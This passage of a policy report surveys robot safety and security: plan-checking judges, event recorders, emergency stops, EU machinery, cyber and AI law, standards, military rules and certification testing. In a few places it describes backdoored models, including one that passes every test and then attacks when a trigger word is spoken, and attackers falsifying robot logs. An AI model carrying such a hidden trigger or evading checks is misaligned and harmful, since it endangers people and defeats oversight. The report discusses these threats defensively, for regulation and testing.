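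False alarms could be a bigger problem in a home than in these tests, because harmful plans should be much rarer there. If one plan in 10,000 were harmful, a checker that caught it but also rejected 1% of the harmless ones would raise about 100 false alarms for each harmful plan it caught. Many owners would turn it off.

Both systems check plans made of steps such as "go to the kitchen" or "pick up the glass". Neither would detect a worn motor that squeezes the glass too hard, or an intruder who sends commands straight to the motors. PROTEA also assumes that its judge is trustworthy. If the same supplier provides the planner and the judge, one backdoor could affect both.

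### Recording what happened

An event recorder stores a robot's sensor readings, commands and movements. Arnold and Scheutz object that such a recorder lets people examine decisions only after the robot has made them. The record comes too late to protect the first victim, but what investigators learn from it can protect people from thousands of other robots with the same fault. The recorders on Flight 72 let investigators reconstruct a failure that lasted less than two seconds, which no witness could have done. Records can also help to settle blame, as in the case of the patient with the broken hip.

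An attacker with complete control of a robot's computer may be able to delete or falsify its records. The recorder should therefore be a separate device that can add entries but not change old ones, and it should send copies elsewhere. It should also take its own measurements of the motors and the stop button, since a compromised computer could otherwise send it false data. In a home, detailed records create another privacy risk. Storing motor currents and commands, without continuous video, would reduce that risk and still let investigators answer many questions about a malfunction.

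### Who should be able to stop the robot?

Attackers can try to use any override built for a robot's rightful operator. The Vision 60's emergency stop, for example, works without a login. A password would keep strangers from using it, but would also delay a legitimate user who had forgotten the password and needed to stop the robot as it moved toward someone.

Much of this conflict disappears if stopping and steering have different rules. Anybody standing next to a delivery robot should be able to stop it with a physical button. An unnecessary stop usually only delays a delivery, and a remote hacker can't press the button. Steering the robot, changing its software and restarting it after an emergency stop should all require proof of authority.

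A stop button that anyone can press is less suitable for robots that can't stop safely. A visitor who cuts the power to a humanoid while it is supporting a patient might injure the patient. Anyone can press an escalator's stop button without giving a reason, but *The Law of Stop* cites rules that make it an offence to do so without reasonable cause. A fine may deter pranks, but it is unlikely to deter somebody who wants to hurt people.

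The officials in RAND's exercise would have liked a way to shut down thousands of compromised robots at once. A manufacturer could build such a remote stop, but anyone who stole the key could then stop every robot whenever they chose. Requiring two people to approve the command would make theft harder but slow the response to an emergency. The manufacturer could also restrict the command to a safe stop, so that a thief could not use it to steer the robots.

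In homes, several people may have a reasonable claim to control the same robot. *The Effects of Stakeholder Perceptions on the Use of Humanoid Robots* found that older people rated the ability to control a robot and switch it off for privacy more highly than caregivers did. It also cites earlier studies in which caregivers disagreed about whether older people should be in charge of the robot, mainly because of security concerns. Leineweber and colleagues list restricting access to prevent harm among the unsettled questions in their review.

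Relatives may want remote access too. *Beyond Companionship* (2025), a study of robotic pets for older adults, points out that moving or speaking through a robot in someone's home can be caring or intrusive. It recommends lights or sounds that tell the person at home who is connected and whether someone is controlling the robot remotely. These signals would also help expose a hijacker, unless the hijacker could turn them off.

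A shutdown signal does not settle who should have the final say over a robot. If a woman with dementia can switch off her robot, she can also switch off its reminders to take her tablets. If only her daughter can switch it off, a stranger who steals the daughter's password has more control over the robot than the woman who lives with it.

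## Laws and standards

A manufacturer can leave out any of these safeguards unless a law, a standard or a customer requires it. For decades, the rules for dangerous machines dealt with accidents, while separate rules and guidelines dealt with attacks on computers. The two subjects call for different reasoning, because a safety engineer estimates how often a brake will fail by chance, whereas a security engineer assumes that an attacker is looking for the weakest point.

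The EU's Machinery Directive of 2006 required control systems to withstand operating stresses, hardware and software faults, and foreseeable human error, but it did not mention attackers. Conformance, a consultancy that advises manufacturers, lists protection against malicious corruption among the new features of the law that will soon replace the directive.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), or Machinery Regulation, is one of three EU laws that matter for robots. The Cyber Resilience Act of 2024 covers almost any product with software that can connect to a network or another device. The AI Act, also of 2024, covers AI systems, and *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) has changed how that act applies to machinery.

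| Law | What it adds | When it applies | Robots mostly outside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machinery Regulation | Machines must stay safe despite faults and foreseeable attacks | From 20 January 2027 | Cars, aircraft, weapons and many household appliances |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Makers must fix security flaws and supply updates | Reporting duties since 11 September 2026, the rest from 11 December 2027 | Medical devices, cars and purely military products |
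| AI Act requirements, rewritten for machinery | Human oversight, record-keeping and resistance to attacks on the AI | By 2 August 2028 | The same as for the Machinery Regulation |

### Faults and attacks in one list

The Machinery Regulation sets the health and safety requirements that a machine must meet before a company can sell it in the EU. DGUV's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, a guide from Germany's statutory accident insurers, explains that only the old Machinery Directive applies until 19 January 2027, and only the new regulation applies from 20 January 2027.

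The regulation puts both causes of failure in a single list. Control systems must withstand "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties", and a fault in their hardware or logic must not create a hazard. Separate provisions on corruption add that:

- connecting another device, directly or remotely, must not make the machine dangerous;
- the manufacturer must identify the software and data that safety depends on, and protect them against accidental and intentional corruption;
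- the machine must collect evidence of any intervention in its software, legitimate or not.

For the maker of the hospital's delivery robot, it therefore makes little difference whether an intruder or a frozen program disables the pause button. Once someone gives a stop command, nothing may prevent the machine from stopping, and the emergency stop must work in every operating mode. The regulation does not require the emergency stop to cut the power directly, so a manufacturer could still try to show that a software stop is reliable enough.

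Further rules apply to mobile robots that work without a constant operator. A remote supervisor may only start the robot, stop it or move it to a safe position. Someone who stole the supervisor's password would therefore gain much less than full remote control, unless they could also rewrite the software that enforces the limit. The robot must also be unable to operate when the supervisory function is inactive. Read strictly, this means that one network failure could halt a whole fleet, as probably happened in Wuhan. But the regulation also requires that a lost connection not create a hazard, so manufacturers will also have to consider where their robots stop.

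Much depends on how "reasonably foreseeable" is interpreted. A company that ignored a published flaw can hardly claim that an attack that exploits it was unforeseeable. It is harder to judge whether a new kind of attack was foreseeable, although AI tools that find flaws quickly should make more attacks foreseeable.

The regulation also mainly covers injury and damage to health, so it does little about a hijacked robot that spies on a family. It excludes household appliances covered by EU electrical or radio equipment law, and these probably include the robot vacuums that strangers have taken over. The manufacturer of a humanoid that does housework might argue that it is an excluded appliance too, which would be a poor result because a humanoid is stronger than other household robots.

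The Machinery Regulation requires certain records to be kept, solely to show national authorities that a machine complies. Logs of interventions and safety software versions must remain available for five years after each upload, and data on the decisions of a software-based safety system for one year. A patient injured by a robot would have to rely on other law to see these records.

### Machines that go on learning

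The regulation sets special requirements for machines with "self-evolving behaviour" that operate with varying levels of autonomy. Such a machine must not act beyond its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at all times. It also must not change its own settings or rules, even while learning, if the change could create a hazard.

The limit on tasks resembles the scope condition for designed autonomy, and it works well for a robot that carries medicines along certain corridors. It restricts a humanoid much less if the defined task is to help around the house. The duty to keep the machine correctable is also vague. Perlo and colleagues ask whether it means adjusting the robot's actions as they happen, sending it a new model or something else, and who should be watching. They also call the one-year rule for records contradictory, because the AI Act requires at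 least six months. This complaint is weaker, since a manufacturer that keeps the data for a year satisfies both rules.

Manufacturers can assess many machines themselves, but an independent testing body must assess self-evolving machine-learning systems that ensure safety functions, such as one that detects people and stops an arm. When such a system is built into a machine, only that system must be independently assessed. A learned planner that decides how to pour from a kettle may therefore not need independent assessment if a simpler layer is responsible for safety.

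This gives manufacturers a reason to keep learned models out of safety functions, which is broadly what Barez recommends. But the learned model still has to judge what an action means, and the regulation may not require anyone outside the company to examine it. The regulation also does not define "self-evolving", so it is unclear whether the term covers a model that stops learning before the robot goes on sale.

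### The AI Act after the 2026 changes

The European Union's AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, including some that are safety components of other products. Robot makers were due to follow these duties alongside the Machinery Regulation, and in 2025 Perlo and colleagues complained that the overlap was confusing. Under a 2026 amendment, most of these duties will no longer apply directly to machinery. The European Commission must instead add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

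The new requirements for machinery will have to reflect the AI Act's rules on risk management, human oversight, robustness, cybersecurity and the reporting of serious incidents. The act's cybersecurity article mentions poisoned training data and inputs designed to cause a model to make mistakes. The machinery requirements should therefore cover backdoors like the one that made a robot arm cut a toy hand.

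The Machinery Regulation will apply to robots for about 18 months without these additions. EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows European policy on workplace risks, notes that the regulation has no official standards on AI yet, but its general requirements apply in full. From January 2027, manufacturers will have to protect their robots' safety software, with little agreed guidance on how to do so for a neural network.

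Surgical robots are medical devices and remain directly under the AI Act. Their high-risk duties also start on 2 August 2028. A company that has lawfully sold even one unit of a model before that date can keep selling that model without meeting the duties, as long as the design does not change significantly. This spares companies from redesigning equipment that already works, but it also gives them a reason to keep an old design when a better one would be safer.

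### Flaws found after the sale

A robot that is secure when sold may not be secure a year later, and the Cyber Resilience Act deals mainly with this problem. Manufacturers must not sell products with known exploitable flaws. They must also fix flaws found during a support period, normally at least five years, and provide the security updates for free.

The act covers the manufacturer's own cloud services if the product needs them for one of its functions. This matters for robots because the DJI and Shark flaws were in the companies' servers. The act also applies to flaws that could not injure anyone, so it covers the spying and abusive speech that machinery law mostly does not.

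One part, in force since September, requires manufacturers to send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw, and a fuller notification within 72 hours. The duty also covers flaws in robots they sold years ago. Manufacturers do not have to report a flaw that a researcher has privately reported to them if nobody has exploited it, so most of the robot flaws that researchers have disclosed would not have triggered the duty.

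Quick software updates can also create risks. Perlo and colleagues report that Chinese officials announced rules for remote software updates to autonomous vehicles, because an update can conceal a defect or contain a new bug. A rushed security fix might, for example, accidentally slow a robot's braking. The Machinery Regulation's stricter rules for "substantial modifications" apply only to changes that the manufacturer did not foresee or plan, so a routine security update should not require a new assessment. This lets manufacturers release updates quickly but leaves them to check that each one is safe.

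### Standards for robots

Laws of this kind set out what a machine must achieve, and technical standards describe how to achieve it. Standards are usually voluntary, but EU authorities presume that a manufacturer who follows an official *harmonised standard* has met the matching legal requirement. Manufacturers who don't follow it must prove compliance another way.

| Document | What a maker has to do | Does it bind? |
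|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218 (2025), for industrial robots and the cells they work in | Assess risks, provide reliable stops and other safety functions, and deal with cybersecurity where it affects safety | Only if a law or contract requires it |
| ISO 25785-1, for robots that balance actively | Nothing yet, because the standard is still in development | No |
| BS 8611, a British guide to ethical robot design | Look for ethical hazards as well as physical ones | No |
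| China's 2026 standards system for humanoids and embodied AI | Nothing directly, because it is a plan for other standards | Not by itself, though the state can make individual standards mandatory |

ISO 10218 is the most developed of these, and its 2025 revision added security to a standard that had been about accidents. It is less useful for walking robots because it was first developed for robot arms, which stay upright without power. In May 2025 the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) announced work on a standard for humanoids. The hardest question in writing it is probably what an emergency stop should do to a robot that falls over when it loses power. The Machinery Regulation requires an emergency stop to work as quickly as possible "without creating additional risks", but engineers can't design a stop that meets this requirement without knowing how much risk a fall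 adds.

Of the four, only BS 8611 is mainly about ethics. Its guidance for designers covers harm to people's psychological and social wellbeing, including deception and overdependence. A designer who followed it would have to consider that people might obey a robot that is wrong. But the guidance is voluntary, so a company can sell a robot without following it. Langman and colleagues object that letting organisations write their own ethical policies allows "moral loopholes", and conclude that robots need enforceable rules.

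China published its standards system in February 2026. The system sets priorities in six areas but does not itself require companies to report where they use robots or how work changes as a result (Liu, 2026, *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag*). It could still have a large influence, because many leading makers of humanoids are Chinese and are likely to design for the standards that follow from it.

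### Military robots

The Machinery Regulation excludes weapons and machines designed for military or police use. In the United States, the main rule for autonomous weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. It defines a failure, roughly, as a real or apparent loss of intended function, or an inability to perform as designed. It lists causes including malfunctions, human error, coding errors, and enemy cyberattacks, jamming, false signals and supply chain infiltration.

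The definition therefore covers both malfunction and attack, and did so a decade before European machinery law. The directive requires the robustness that Klincewicz discusses, and the department has to test weapons against opponents who adapt. Senior officials must also review many autonomous weapons before development and again before use. However, the directive does not ban such weapons, and because it is internal policy, the department can change it or waive the review.

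Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at UN meetings in Geneva for more than a decade, but they have not settled whether international rules should be legally binding.

### Limiting what robots can do

Some researchers think existing rules do not go far enough. Vermeer and colleagues at RAND arrange their proposals as a pyramid. At the base, manufacturers design robots to fail safely. The middle layer is mandatory protection against tampering and hacking. At the top, governments use liability, standards and, in the most dangerous cases, bans.

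They also want robots to be specialised. A robot should have only the hardware and software that its job needs, and the manufacturer should have to justify anything more. For example, a delivery robot doesn't need hands, and if it is built without them, a hacker can't make it pick up a scalpel. The same limit helps if the robot malfunctions, so this is one of the few measures that work without anyone having to find out what went wrong.

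One of their example rules would let robots accept software updates only while parked and wired to an authorised charging station. This would prevent an update from failing in the middle of a task, but it would not help if an attacker had taken over the manufacturer's update system. Another rule would have radio transmitters order robots to stay away from oil refineries and other vulnerable places, but anyone who could copy the signal might use it to keep robots away from any place they chose.

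Vermeer and colleagues would ban armed, generally capable robots for civilians, and they suggest keeping artificial general intelligence (AGI) out of the software that controls mobile robots. The ban on armed robots is fairly easy to define, but a ban on AGI is harder because robots already run on general-purpose language models and experts disagree about what would count as AGI. The RAND team admits that companies could follow the wording of a ban while avoiding its purpose, and that inspectors might be unable to check so many robots.

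Their main reservation is that restrictions could hold back innovation. The abilities that make a robot dangerous in the wrong hands are usually the ones that make it worth buying, and the team finds few, if any, broad restrictions that would not harm competitiveness. The team also sees a security problem for the United States, because it fears dependence on Chinese robots. A restriction that drove American manufacturers out of business could increase the risk it was meant to reduce. The team also suggests requiring foreign companies to meet the same rules before selling in the United States, which would protect American manufacturers at home but not in export markets.

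### Testing robots before they are sold

Perlo and colleagues propose letting companies build capable robots but requiring them to prove that the robots are safe. National bodies would certify each robot before the public could use it. The manufacturer would have to publish how it trained the model, where the robot is supposed to work and how the robot performed in safety tests, and auditors would check these statements. Requirements would depend on the risk, so a child's toy would face different tests from an autonomous limousine.

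Somebody would have to be able to do the testing. Perlo and colleagues doubt that laboratories that now check materials and locking mechanisms could evaluate a robot that makes its own plans, and there are few good benchmarks for one. Because nobody can try every situation, testers increasingly have to rely on statistics. Suppose a regulator wants to be 95% confident that a robot fails to notice a person less than once in 10,000 encounters. If the encounters are independent and realistic, the robot has to pass this many in a row:

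ln(0.05) / ln(0.9999) ≈ 30,000

A large company could do this in simulation, though the simulation might leave something out. A small company might struggle, especially if it had to start again after every major update.

The calculation also applies only to chance failures. A robot with a backdoor could pass all 30,000 tests and then attack the first person who said the trigger word. Certification therefore protects better against malfunctions than against hidden attacks. To guard against hidden attacks, regulators would also need to examine where the model came from. The Eiliko case also raises a concern about risk categories, because a small toy needs little testing for physical force but may need as much security as a much stronger robot.

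### Is slow government the biggest risk?

Liu argues that the main danger is "governance lag", the delay between a change in how companies use robots and an effective response from public institutions. Such a delay would make every other risk worse. Liu reasons that governments can limit a harm only if they notice it and have the means to act, and that AI-controlled robots could make both harder. A software update might spread an improved model to many kinds of robot, and the company that controls the model may be far from the people the robots affect.

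Liu is mostly concerned with jobs. Liu's proposed remedies include compulsory reports on where companies use robots, duties for every company in the supply chain, and reviews that start automatically when robot use rises quickly. In one example, a review begins if robots' operating hours in a warehouse grow by more than 20% in a year while workers' hours on the same tasks fall by more than 10%. Liu says nobody has tested these thresholds.

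The reports could also improve safety, because they would include each system's version and where it operates, so an authority could quickly find the hospitals whose robots share a flaw. This information would be just as useful to an attacker, and the authority would have to guard it carefully.

Recent European experience supports part of Liu's argument. EU legislators postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. But the Machinery Regulation suggests that rules can take effect late even when legislators foresee the risks. They agreed on rules for learning machines and malicious attacks in 2023, before many humanoids were on sale, but gave manufacturers three and a half years to prepare.

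Liu's argument also does not show that government delay is the "biggest risk". Liu accepts that delay may not cause more direct harm than job losses and calls it a "risk multiplier", which is hard to compare with the risks it multiplies. Liu also acknowledges that robots running on general AI models are still mostly in research, pilots or early commercial use. A government that hurried could do damage too, for example by banning a type of care robot that would have prevented more injuries than it caused.

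Early regulation is easiest to justify when it doesn't reduce what a robot can do. A manufacturer can add a direct power cut-off or a separate recorder to a delivery robot without making it worse at delivering medicines, and adding either costs less at the design stage than after the company has sold thousands of robots. Limiting a care robot's strength also burdens patients who need help getting out of bed, so regulators should want much better evidence of danger before requiring it.
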